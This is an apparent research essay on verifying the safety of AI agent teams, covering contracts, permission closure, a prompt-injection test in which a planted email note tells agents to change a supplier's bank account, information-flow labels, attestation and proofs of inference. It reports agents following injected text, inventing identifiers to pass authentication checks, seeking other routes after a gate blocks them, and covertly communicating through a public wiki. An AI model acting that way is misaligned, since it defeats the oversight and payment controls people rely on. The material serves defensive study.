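- Gate: no payment above $1,000 leaves without such a signature, assuming that every "valid" answer is correct.

The checker's guarantee doesn't depend on the gate, so the auditor can establish it first. The gate relies on exactly this guarantee, so the payment claim holds for the two programs together. An unsigned payment of $50,000 could leave only if the gate sent it despite correct answers from the checker, or if the checker gave a wrong answer, and the auditor has ruled out both. Combining these guarantees doesn't weaken them, whereas the error limits for a neural network's blocks can multiply from one block to the next.

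*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that this rule is sound for communicating programs. It also proves the converse, that whenever two programs together satisfy a claim, some assumption would let an auditor check them separately. But the proof uses the second program's entire behaviour as the assumption, and an auditor who had to understand all of that would gain nothing. The method saves work only when the assumption is short, as it is for the signature checker.

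Circular guarantees need more care. Suppose the gate's limit can change, and a settings program adjusts it to match the largest recent payment. The auditor establishes two facts:

- Gate: no unsigned payment is above $1,000, assuming that the limit is at most $1,000.
- Settings program: the limit is at most $1,000, assuming that no recent unsigned payment was above $1,000.

The two programs' guarantees don't ensure that payments and the limit both stay within $1,000. If the limit is $5,000 and the company has just paid an unsigned invoice for $5,000, both programs' assumptions are false, so neither program has broken its guarantee.

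The argument becomes sound once the auditor adds the order of events. Suppose the limit starts at $1,000, and the settings program changes it only at midnight, based on past payments. Any failure would have to begin with a first violation. That couldn't be a payment over $1,000, because the limit was still at most $1,000 when the gate sent it, and it couldn't be a limit above $1,000, because every earlier payment was within $1,000. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which writes times into the assumptions, traces this kind of induction to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981.

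Induction over time works for claims that something never happens, because any violation has a first moment. It can fail for claims that something will eventually happen, because their violations have no such moment. Suppose one agent will approve a payment once another has reserved the funds, and the other will reserve the funds once the first has approved. Both can wait forever without breaking a guarantee. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes this problem and the special proof rules for avoiding it. Most safety claims don't have this problem because they say that a system will never do something, but a claim that every incident will eventually reach a human does have it.

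For agents, the guarantees have to come from software that restricts the model's actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes such software. In its refund example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and guarantees that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. A monitor checks each tool call, blocks the first one that permanently breaks the assumption or the guarantee, and identifies which one was broken. The paper calls this a first step toward combining contracts for several agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that nobody had yet demonstrated compositional guarantees for agents' plans at scale.

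### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that auditors can approve an unsafe system if they skip the assumptions and approve each agent separately. Suppose one agent can add accounts to the bank's list of approved payees, and another can pay anyone on the list. Neither agent alone can pay a stranger, but together they can.

The formal counterexample has three elements: the power to add a payee, *u*₁; the power to pay a listed payee, *u*₂; and the forbidden outcome, *f*. A single rule says that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. The closure of a set of powers is everything that someone can reach from it by applying the rules repeatedly:

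```
closure of {u1}      = {u1}           safe
closure of {u2}      = {u2}           safe
closure of {u1, u2}  = {u1, u2, f}    unsafe
```

The failure requires a rule with at least two prerequisites. If every rule had a single prerequisite, the pair could reach nothing that one of the agents couldn't reach alone, so checking each agent separately would be enough.

The theorem treats the agents as if they pooled all their powers. This is reasonable even for agents that never exchange messages, because they can affect each other through shared data. For example, an addition to the payee list on Monday changes what the paying agent can do on Tuesday. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) makes this point about shared data in general. It adds that dividing permissions among several agents makes no new outcome reachable, since one agent with all the permissions could do the same things. It is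 still a mistake to approve agents one at a time when the safety claim is about all of them.

The closure is easy to compute. Suppose there are two rules:

```
add payee + pay listed payee     -> pay a stranger
pay a stranger + raise the limit -> empty the account
```

One agent can add payees and raise the limit, and the other can pay listed payees. The procedure works as follows:

1. Give each rule a counter for the powers it still needs. Both counters start at 2.
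2. Go through the team's powers and reduce the counter of every rule that needs each one. The first rule's counter falls to 0 and the second's to 1.
3. When a counter reaches 0, add that rule's result to the team's powers. The team can now pay a stranger, so the second counter also falls to 0, and the team can empty the account.
4. Stop when there are no powers left to process, and check whether the team has reached anything forbidden.

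With *n* powers and *m* rules of at most *k* prerequisites each, the number of steps grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. A system with 1,000 powers and 5,000 rules of three prerequisites each needs about 16,000 steps, which take a computer almost no time. Spera proves that detecting outcomes that need several powers at once is P-complete, so a computer can do it efficiently but probably can't do it much faster by splitting the work among many processors.

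Another of Spera's complexity results looks wrong. Spera claims that deciding whether a set of powers is a minimal unsafe set, one that becomes safe if any single power is removed, is coNP-complete and therefore probably intractable. But by the paper's own definitions, an auditor can test a set of ten powers by computing 11 closures, one for the full set and one with each power left out. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take too long, however. If an outcome needs 20 ingredients and either of two powers can supply each one, there are about a million minimal combinations. An auditor with a particular team in mind doesn't need the list and can check whether that team is safe by computing one closure.

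Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades and that the closure procedure is equivalent to a form of logical inference whose theory dates from 1976. According to the paper, a provisional patent covers its methods.

Spera measured how often joint prerequisites occur in 900 records of tasks that use several tools, taken from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of the records, at least one step needed several earlier results at once. This figure counts ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so it is not a rate of danger. Rules with several prerequisites are therefore common, and the theorem's main condition often holds. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in one of the two benchmarks, and Spera has not yet finished a planned replication on two others.

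Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for dangerous combinations of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to give an agent new functions. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry, 651 passed when checked alone. These form 211,575 pairs, and a scanner flagged 22% of them because their combined powers matched a forbidden pattern, such as reading files and sending data over the network. After human review of a sample, the researchers estimated that about 18% of the flagged pairs were real risks. That amounts to thousands of risky pairs that checking each skill alone would miss.

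### A check of a whole accounts team

In the AgentDojo experiment, Alhindi used seL4 to confine one agent at a time. In the same paper, Alhindi built a team of agents on seL4 and checked the whole team before it started.

The check uses a rule of thumb from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

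- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If an agent needs all three, a human should approve its actions, or the developer should validate them in another reliable way. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user approves a request without reading it.

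Alhindi's team pays a small firm's suppliers. It has five agents, and each satisfies the rule when considered alone:

| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data | What it can change | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Supplier email | None | Nothing | Keeps the rule |
| Invoice | None | Orders and receipts | Ledger | Breaks it |
| Coordinator | None | Bank status | Ledger, payee list, whether other agents run | Breaks it |
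| Approval | None | Orders and receipts | Ledger, approvals | Breaks it |
| Payment | None | Bank status | Ledger, payments | Breaks it |

The last column comes from a graph of how text can move between the agents. The checking program builds and uses it in four steps:

1. List the functions that each agent holds a capability for.
2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can pass text to the second, either over a direct link or through a tool that one writes to and the other reads.
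3. Follow the arrows from the agents that receive untrusted input, and separately from those with private data.
4. Flag every agent that both kinds of data can reach and that can change something.

Text from a supplier's email can travel over direct links to the invoice agent and then to the coordinator. It can also reach the approval and payment agents, because they read the ledger where the invoice agent writes notes. The ledger is meant to make the team accountable by recording which agent did what, but an attacker can also use it to pass text between agents.

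Alhindi repaired the team by replacing the email agent with an extractor, a small program with no language model. It returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, or reports that the email isn't an invoice. No agent reads the rest of the supplier's email.

Alhindi tested both teams with a malicious email that contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The results over 40 runs of each team were:

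| Outcome | Original team | Repaired team |
|---|---|---|
| The note reached the coordinator | 23 | 0 |
| A supplier's account changed | 7 | 0 |
| A payment went to the attacker | 0 | 0 |

No money was lost in the original team because each invoice had been approved with the old account details. The next payment to that supplier would have gone to the attacker's account.

Forty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 7%, so most of the assurance about the repaired team has to come from the graph. That assurance depends partly on an exemption in Alhindi's program, which treats untrusted text as stopping at the extractor because the extractor passes on only checked fields. If the supplier field could hold a whole sentence, an attacker might put the instruction there, and the graph wouldn't show it. So the auditor also has to read the extractor's code, which is an ordinary local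 check.

The labels also need review, because a person decides which functions return untrusted or private data. If the firm's order records included delivery notes written by suppliers, someone would have to label the records as untrusted too.

### When checking the whole is cheap

Alhindi's check covers all five agents at once, but the auditor doesn't have to understand any of them. The auditor needs only a description of who can call which function and who can pass text to whom. Checking a whole system can therefore take little work, provided that this description is small and complete.

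Franco and Gershenson (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. In their simplest example, sender 1 transmits code 1 and sender 2 transmits code 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program only if it gets code 1, and receiver 2 only if it gets code 2. Each agent is harmless alone, and so are the mismatched pairs. A list of approved agents would have to include all four to permit every safe pair, but it would then also permit the dangerous pairing of sender 1 with receiver 1.

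They also prove that predicting a team's behaviour can be intractable even when each agent is trivial to check. Deciding whether such a team will ever make a dangerous request is PSPACE-complete, and the time required by every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the team.

These results concern what a team will do. Alhindi's check covers what the team could do if every agent behaved as badly as its permissions allow, which is much easier to determine. Both receivers have permission to run the dangerous program, so a permissions check would flag them whichever sender they worked with, even in the harmless pairs. The check is easy to run but produces false alarms like these, which are often acceptable because the developer can remove a permission or add a gate.

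The combined permissions of a set of skills also stay the same when the model changes, even though the model's behavior may not. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models the same pairs of skills and the same request to download and run a script. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, while Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine.

The accounts team is a hard test of whether the description is small. Including its drivers and network software, it has 22 isolated components with 43 channels between them. The report listing their capabilities is 60,207 lines long, about 300 times the length of the payment gate's code, and no auditor will read it closely. But a program can read it, and Alhindi's algorithm is short enough for an auditor to write an independent version. The auditor can then concentrate on the labels, the tools' code and the policy file, which lists each agent's tools and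 contacts. If the software that turns the policy file into a system added a channel by mistake, the channel would appear in the report and therefore in the graph.

Speed isn't an obstacle either. *Agentproof* (2026) checks the workflow graphs of four common agent frameworks, for instance to see whether an agent can reach a destructive tool without human review. Graphs with up to 5,000 nodes take less than a second to check.

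Completeness is harder to achieve. The seL4 kernel refuses any call or link that the description omits, but it controls only what happens inside the seL4 system. The agents all reach their language model through one relay program outside that system, on the host computer. If the relay mixed up two agents' conversations, text could move between them by a route that isn't in the graph. Alhindi therefore lists the relay among the parts that users must trust.

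Most companies would start from a less reliable description, because their agents' permissions are spread over access tokens, shared files, network rules and framework code. Wang and colleagues had to infer each skill's powers by searching its text and code for patterns, which helps explain why most of their scanner's hits were false alarms. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examines 13 configurations of the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI to determine which groups of participants can jointly bring about each of 599 outcomes. It reports ways around the command controls in Codex and OpenCode, so a description based on the intended controls would have been wrong.

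### Teams that change while running

Alhindi's accounts team can't change after it starts. Many agents create helpers or install new tools as they work, so a description written beforehand goes out of date.

One solution is to check each change before it takes effect. Spera shows that adding a rule requires at most one more run of the closure procedure, and Wang and colleagues' check of a new skill takes less than a millisecond. This works only if every change passes through a component that can block it and someone knows what each new tool can do.

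The alternative is to restrict the changes so that the original result stays valid. Two results from 1976 show how much the restrictions matter. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that when programs can change permissions by sufficiently general rules, no algorithm can always determine whether someone will eventually gain a given permission. Jones, Lipton and Snyder found that under simpler rules, an algorithm can answer this question in time proportional to the size of the system.

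A simple restriction would be enough for the accounts team. The coordinator could create helpers but give them only permissions it already has, and the helpers could communicate directly only with the coordinator and one another. The auditor could then treat the coordinator and its helpers as one agent with the coordinator's original permissions and contacts, so the graph wouldn't change however many helpers there were. If a helper could open its own connection to the mailbox, untrusted text would have a new way into the team, and the auditor would have to run the check again.

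## Which safety claims can be written as rules on actions

Alhindi could check the whole accounts team with little effort because the danger was simple to describe. It arises when untrusted text and private data both reach an agent that can change something. The payment claim is also simple to describe, but the honesty claim isn't. Many of the claims people care about fall somewhere between these two.

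### Boundary properties and content properties

A boundary property is a claim about the actions that leave a system, and an auditor can state it without interpreting the model's words. The payment claim is a boundary property because it involves only a payee, an amount and a signature. A content property is a claim about the meaning or intent of what a model says, such as the claim that it doesn't deceive anyone.

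Moon and Varshney's containment proofs cover only boundary properties. They argue that the high-consequence failures people fear most from agents are violations of these properties. Their examples include stealing model weights, making irreversible payments, destroying files and tampering with monitoring systems. The table sorts ten claims.

| Claim | Kind | What a gate would need |
|---|---|---|
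| No payment above $1,000 leaves without a signature | Boundary | The payee, amount and signature |
| No supplier gets more than $5,000 a day | Boundary | A running total for each supplier and a reliable clock |
| The agent sends nothing after its user revokes access | Boundary | A record of the revocation |
| The agent contacts only approved websites | Boundary | The destination of every network request |
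| The model's weights never leave the company's servers | Boundary | Control of every route out, and a way to track copies |
| The agent never emails personal data to strangers | Mixed | The recipient, and a judgement about what the text contains |
| The agent reveals when its user is busy but not why | Mixed | A comparison with what it would have revealed if the reason were different |
| The agent doesn't sabotage the code it writes | Mixed | A specification of what the code should do |
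| The agent doesn't flatter its user | Content | A judgement about whether the praise is deserved |
| The agent doesn't deceive its operator | Content | The truth, what the model has represented internally, and what the operator will conclude |

The daily limit would block the sixth of the $900 invoices that got past the original payment rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves which rules of this kind a gate can enforce perfectly, meaning that it stops every violation and never interferes with an agent that obeys the rule. Any violation must become certain at a definite moment, and the gate must be able to recognise that moment from its records. Spending limits and revocation both meet these conditions.

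The gate can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent requests a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed. The company would have to change the rule, for example by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

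The claim about personal data is harder because software has to judge what an email contains, and it makes mistakes. Ray put an AI judge in front of an agent's tool calls for 949 runs of AgentDojo. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the judge blocked 78% of the calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate test of 11 judges, a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action increased the rate at which eight of them missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points.

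### Permitted actions with the wrong purpose

Suppose the company asks a coding agent to write a routine that detects duplicate invoices, and the agent deliberately leaves a gap that lets one supplier collect twice. The agent has only written a file it had permission to write. Sistla and colleagues, who built the Tether monitor, say that formal guardrails can't prevent such attacks, which break no rule about the flow of data, without making the agent less useful. This seems too strong for code that has its own specification. If the specification says that the routine must flag any two invoices with the same supplier and number, requiring a proof that the code meets it would expose the gap. But somebody has to write each specification, and most code doesn't have one.

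*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a gate that watches one run at a time fails even with a good specification. A scheduling assistant may tell people when its user is free, but what it offers must not depend on why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the meeting is a confidential interview, everything else is the same, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are true and permitted, so only comparing the two runs shows that the reason for the meeting may have affected the choice.

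The rule can be written precisely:

> If two runs have the same request and the same free and busy times, they must offer the same slots.

No single run can break this rule, because a run is always consistent with itself. A gate that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any violation, even with a more intelligent judge.

Pandey and colleagues showed the assistant's steps to nine language models, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked anything. The ninth blocked the run in three trials, but it also blocked a harmless version in one. When the models saw both runs together, eight detected the problem in every trial and the other detected it in 17 of 30.

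An auditor can make this comparison by copying a calendar, changing only the reason for a meeting, and running the assistant again. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way and found no leaks in 80 trials, which is compatible with a leak rate of up to 3.7%. The auditor needs many runs because an assistant that chooses among free slots at random will sometimes give different answers.

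Giving the assistant only the free and busy times is simpler. The claim then becomes a boundary property about what the assistant can read, which an auditor can check locally. However, the assistant can't use the reasons for the busy times even when they would help, for example to work out which meeting could move.

Some failures that develop over several permitted actions are easier to stop. In 22 of 60 runs of another of their tests, an agent gradually disclosed more of a calendar than its user had agreed to. A guard that compared each action with the user's purpose left 20 failures, while a guard that kept a running total of disclosures left none.

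Rules that depend on the history of a task are only as reliable as that history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that more discriminating rules can depend on records that an attacker can write to. The agent can also supply false information. Dantas and colleagues describe models that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and that found other unsafe routes after a gate blocked the direct one. This is another reason for the payment gate to rely on an employee's signature, which the agent can't produce.

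### Four obstacles to writing the rule

Even when a claim is clearly about actions, it can be hard to find the right rule. Christodorescu and colleagues identify four obstacles, which are easiest to see in their example of a web-browsing agent. The user asks it to post a comment on issue 745 saying that the job is done. The issue is in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. A strict rule would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on the site.

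Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now has to read the discussion and no longer needs to write anything, so the policy has to change. The developer could clear the agent's memory and work out a new policy from the new request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned. If it keeps its memory, text an attacker planted in the issue could influence the new policy.

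A language model is the obvious tool for turning requests into policies, but using one puts a probabilistic component back into the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build a provable defence on such a component. They suggest correcting the model with reliable outside information. For example, SkillFence uses a person's installed apps and browsing history to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. A model could also propose a short policy for the user to approve, although users may lack the expertise to judge it.

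The third obstacle is that the gate may check actions in a form that doesn't show what they do, such as a browser agent's clicks and keystrokes. A system called ceLLMate instead checks the messages that the browser sends to the website, where posting a comment looks different from deleting a project. It relies on website developers to describe what the messages mean.

Even at this level, it is easy to misjudge what an action can do. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) treats every web request as a possible way to send data out, including requests that are only supposed to read a page. It cites OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web, but wrote to a public wiki and used it to communicate with other agents.

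Finally, legitimate instructions can arrive during the task. While summarising issue 745, the agent might find that the issue depends on another one and read that too, which the user would probably want. An attacker can exploit the same flexibility. In an attack on OpenAI's Operator agent, a malicious GitHub issue led the agent to an attacker's page. The agent then copied the user's personal details from a site where it was logged in and pasted them into that page.

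A rule that confines the agent to issue 745 would stop the attack but also prevent the better summary, while a rule that lets it follow any link would permit both. Christodorescu and colleagues say the attack differs from the better summary in where the instruction came from and how much it changes the task. A reasonable compromise for this task might let the agent read linked issues in the same project, but not write anything or visit other sites. Someone would have to find a similar compromise for each kind of task.

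### Rules that check nothing

A rule can look right and pass a formal proof without restricting the program at all. This happened in Moon and Varshney's work on PocketFlow, where language models wrote the specifications from a template. The template had fields for effects such as reading a file, but none for the effects of the document-retrieval workflow. The model given the program's code detected the mismatch and left the closest field empty.

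Suppose the empty field was the list of files the program had read. The rule would then look something like this:

```
for every file in recorded_reads:
    file is inside /work
```

If the program never adds anything to `recorded_reads`, the rule is vacuously true, meaning it holds whatever else the program does. The proof tool accepted the rule, although the rule put no limit on which documents the workflow could retrieve.

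The specification had also passed three automatic checks. The first confirmed that it was well formed. The second removed most of the facts that the proof relied on, and the third introduced an error into the proof. The proof failed in both cases, as it should. But these checks tested the general structure of the proof and didn't test whether each rule had anything to apply to. The model that couldn't see the code did better here because it used an existing field to stand for the missing one.

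An auditor could catch this problem in several ways:

- List every way the program can affect the outside world, and find the field that records each one. Document retrieval would have had no field.
- Ask for an example run in which each rule applies to at least one event. Moon and Varshney propose making this an automatic check.
- Deliberately break the program, for instance by removing the code that restricts it to one folder, and run the proof again. If the proof still passes, the rule isn't testing that restriction.

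The last test is cheap when a proof takes only a few seconds to check, as these did.

The choice of rule language also matters. Ray proves that, in some rule languages, no algorithm can always determine whether a rule forbids anything. Two counters that can go down as well as up are enough to cause this. If counters only go up and the rules compare them with fixed limits, as spending caps do, a program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time. This check wouldn't have caught the empty list, because that rule does forbid some events and the program never recorded any. An auditor therefore has to test the rule and the program together.

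### How labels spread

Information-flow control can turn a claim about personal data into a boundary property. The company labels its customer records as confidential, and the gate blocks anything derived from them, so no judge has to read the emails. But nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the output must carry every label on the input, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain. An agent that has read one confidential record may then be unable to send even a harmless email.

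Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this problem label creep and used a simulation to measure it. Their main experiment works as follows:

1. Each of 1,000 tasks consists of 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The tool calls are divided among five agents.
2. Some tool calls introduce a high-sensitivity label. An agent that makes such a call, or receives or passes on labelled information, keeps the label permanently.
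3. The utility loss is the share of tool calls that introduce the label or run while the agent has it. If this applies to 14 of the 20 calls, the loss is 70%.

The researchers compared nine ways of connecting the agents. Networks with more direct links lost less utility. The rank correlation between link density and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always lost less utility. In a sparse network, a message often has to pass through other agents, and each of those agents keeps the label. With four sensitive tool calls per task, sending everything through a central coordinator added about five percentage points to the loss.

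Using more agents, or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, also reduced label creep. But adding agents can add links to monitor. If every agent is linked to every other, five agents need 10 links and 20 agents need 190. Each link is also another route for an attacker's text, so the network that best limits label creep may be more exposed to prompt injection.

The simulation didn't include a language model, and it counted labelled tool calls rather than failed tasks. A real policy might allow many labelled calls, so less useful work could be lost. But labels spread even when the researchers gave each task an ideal network, in which two agents were directly linked exactly when one needed the other's results. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent the loss, and that systems also need a safe way to remove labels, known as declassification.

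For example, a small program could read the confidential invoices and release only the month's total. An auditor would have to read that program and decide whether the total reveals too much, since in a month with only one invoice, the total would be that invoice's exact amount.

### Narrow tools and general shells

Safety claims are strongest for agents that can take the fewest actions. An agent that can only read invoices, request payments and stop is easy to reason about, but it can't convert an unusual file or repair a broken spreadsheet. Giving it a shell, which runs any command, would let it do both, but a proof that it takes only permitted actions would then guarantee almost nothing.

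FLOWSH is evidence that a shell doesn't have to be this bad. Like Tether, it labels data and checks a command's effects instead of its text. When the policy blocks something, the user can approve it.

Kim and colleagues ran 17 office tasks three times each, along with 19 attacks. They assumed that once the model had read an attacker's text, the attacker controlled everything it did.

| Setup | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
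|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted shell | 51 of 51 | 94% |
| Strict sandbox with fixed permissions | 0 of 39 | 47% |
| FLOWSH without approvals | 0 of 40 | 59% |
| FLOWSH with an ideal approver | 0 of 45 | 88% |

The ideal approver refuses every request that an attack has influenced and grants all the others. Real users are much less careful. Anthropic reports that they approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. But FLOWSH requires fewer requests, with 1.2 per completed task, compared with 6.7 when users are asked about every action that the unrestricted shell couldn't guarantee to be safe.

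Without approvals, FLOWSH completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices handles untrusted data, so the company would probably lose a lot of useful work or have to supply a careful approver.

The guarantee also covers only files and network destinations. FLOWSH can detect when a command contacts the bank, but its rules don't distinguish a $900 payment from a $50,000 one. They also wouldn't stop the agent from writing a faulty duplicate-invoice routine in a folder it is allowed to change. The company could still give its agent a shell, as long as the shell can't reach the bank and every payment has to go through the payment gate.

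## How an outsider can know that the system checked is the one running

Suppose an auditor has read all two hundred lines of the payment gate and found nothing wrong. The company could still run a different program, such as a version that skips the signature check at weekends. Proofs and tests of models have the same weakness, because each covers only the model that was checked. The auditor has to confirm that the system in use is the one that passed the check, preferably without taking the company's word for it.

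### From source code to a signed statement

For the payment gate, the connection takes five steps:

1. The auditor calculates the code's hash, a short number that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The audit report gives the hash, so readers know exactly which version it covers. Model weights can have a hash too.
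2. The auditor compiles the code, because a computer runs compiled code and not the text that the auditor read. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same text always compiles to identical bytes, the auditor can calculate the hash of the program that ought to be running.
3. The company starts the gate in a secure enclave, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. As the program loads, the hardware calculates its hash.
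4. The hardware signs a statement containing that hash, called an attestation, with a key that the company can't extract. The statement can include a random number that the auditor has just chosen, so the company can't reuse an old one. The auditor checks the signature and compares the two hashes.
5. The company publishes the attestation in a log that nobody can quietly alter.

The attestation describes one copy of the gate, and the company might send payments through another. The bank could prevent this by giving its password only to an enclave whose attestation matches the audited code. Any other program then could not make payments. An update would change the hash, and the bank would withhold the password until the auditor had read the new version.

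### Logs that reveal tampering

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, describes a log for recording what AI agents do. Like most logs of this kind, it uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For four entries with hashes h1 to h4:

```
a    = hash(h1, h2)
b    = hash(h3, h4)
root = hash(a, b)
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, its keeper supplies h4 and a. A reader who already has the root calculates h3 from the entry, then b, then the root, and checks that the result matches. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log with 10,000 entries needs 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, which gives the 448 bytes that Zhang measured. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log only adds entries to an older one.

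Someone with full control of the machine can still stop the program, change old entries and build a new tree. Zhang's system doesn't protect against this, and in an audit that person may work for the company being audited. A dishonest log keeper can also show the auditor one log and the public another. Outsiders can detect both tricks by keeping old roots and comparing them, as people can with the public logs of website certificates. Comparing roots can't reveal an event that was never logged, so the payment gate should record each payment before sending it.

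### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A developer may refuse to show an auditor its weights, and the auditor may refuse to show the developer the test questions in case the developer trains on them. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits for this situation. It has six security goals:

- Model verifiability: the attestation includes hashes of the weights and code.
- Audit verifiability: the result comes from an approved version of the test.
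- Confidentiality: the weights and the test data stay secret.
- Transparency: anyone can rebuild the enclave's software and compare it with the published hashes.
- Statelessness: nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
- Output verifiability: users can confirm that a reply came from the audited model.

In the protocol's optional first step, an enclave compresses the model to fit the audit hardware and attests that the small version came from the large one. For the audit, a new enclave creates an encryption key and attests to it. After both parties check this attestation, the developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave runs the test and publishes a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to a single score.

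When users later talk to the model, another enclave loads it and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited model's. Each reply comes with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the reply and the score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for language models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that gap comes from using ordinary processors, since running the model on them costs about 22 times as much as on the GPU even without an enclave. The researchers expect enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps fivefold.

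The prototype also had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, and the uncompressed model on the GPU answered 58.9%, though the two runs also used different context sizes. If users get the uncompressed model, the attestations prove only that the audited model was derived from it, and someone still has to show that the safety results hold for the uncompressed model too.

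### Proof that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a method that attests to less. The hardware measures a public program that contains the guardrail before the developer's private agent loads as secret data. The public program passes the agent's messages through the guardrail and attests to the hashes of the request and the reply.

In tests with the open-source agent OpenClaw, generating a reply took 25% to 38% longer with an enclave than without one. The researchers also altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply in 210 trials, and verification detected every change.

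A user with a valid proof can still receive a harmful reply. Llama Guard 3, the safety filter in one experiment, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the guardrail has to be public for users to calculate its hash, a dishonest developer can test harmful replies on a private copy until one gets through. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail altogether. Because of these gaps, the paper warns against treating a valid proof as proof of safety.

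Another gap in the experiments is that the attestation covered the program that called the filter but not the filter's weights, because Llama Guard 3 and the agent's own model ran on other companies' servers. The payment gate's rule needs no AI model, so proof that the audited gate handled a payment is much more useful than the same kind of proof for the filter.

### Trusting the hardware

An enclave moves trust from the developer to whoever makes and runs the hardware. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer's signing keys, its firmware and the enclave's isolation. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both runs the servers and signs the attestations.

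Researchers have broken the protections of several enclave designs. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks from 2021 to 2025 that used side channels, which are unintended leaks of information, or interfered with how the machine handles interrupts and memory. The company under audit may have the machines in its own building, which gives it a better opportunity to tamper with them than most attackers have. Attestations identify the firmware, so an auditor can refuse versions with known flaws, but this doesn't help with a flaw that only the attacker has found.

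Running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers makes a result harder to fake, because readers can choose which attestation to trust. However, every enclave then receives the weights and the test questions, so breaking any one enclave exposes both. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that such attestation depends on particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

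### Proving the calculation itself

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them as a hash does. With each reply, it sends a proof that a model with those weights produced the reply from the user's prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights. As with proof-carrying code, the recipient doesn't have to trust the provider or its software, although a bug in that software could leak the weights.

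Checking the proof has to be much easier than repeating the calculation. To make this possible, many systems use a method called sumcheck, which suits language models because most of their work consists of long sums. For example, suppose the provider claims that the values of *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + *x* + 2*y* + 4*xy* add up to 22 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The provider sends *g*(*x*) = 8 + 6*x* and claims that it equals *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1).
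2. The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 8 + 14 = 22.
3. The checker picks a random number, such as 5, and calculates *g*(5) = 38. The provider now has to prove that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 38, which has half as many terms.

A provider that falsely claimed a total of 23 would have to send a false *g*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false *g* would almost certainly differ from the true *g* at a random point, and the provider would then have to prove another false sum. Each round halves the number of terms, so 40 rounds reduce a trillion terms to one. The checker compares that term with the numbers the provider committed to at the start.

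These proofs now cover large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system called FlashProve, which is meant to detect, for example, a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another system and compares it with FlashProve and the earlier zkLLM:

| System | Largest model | Reported speed | What one proof covers |
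|---|---|---|---|
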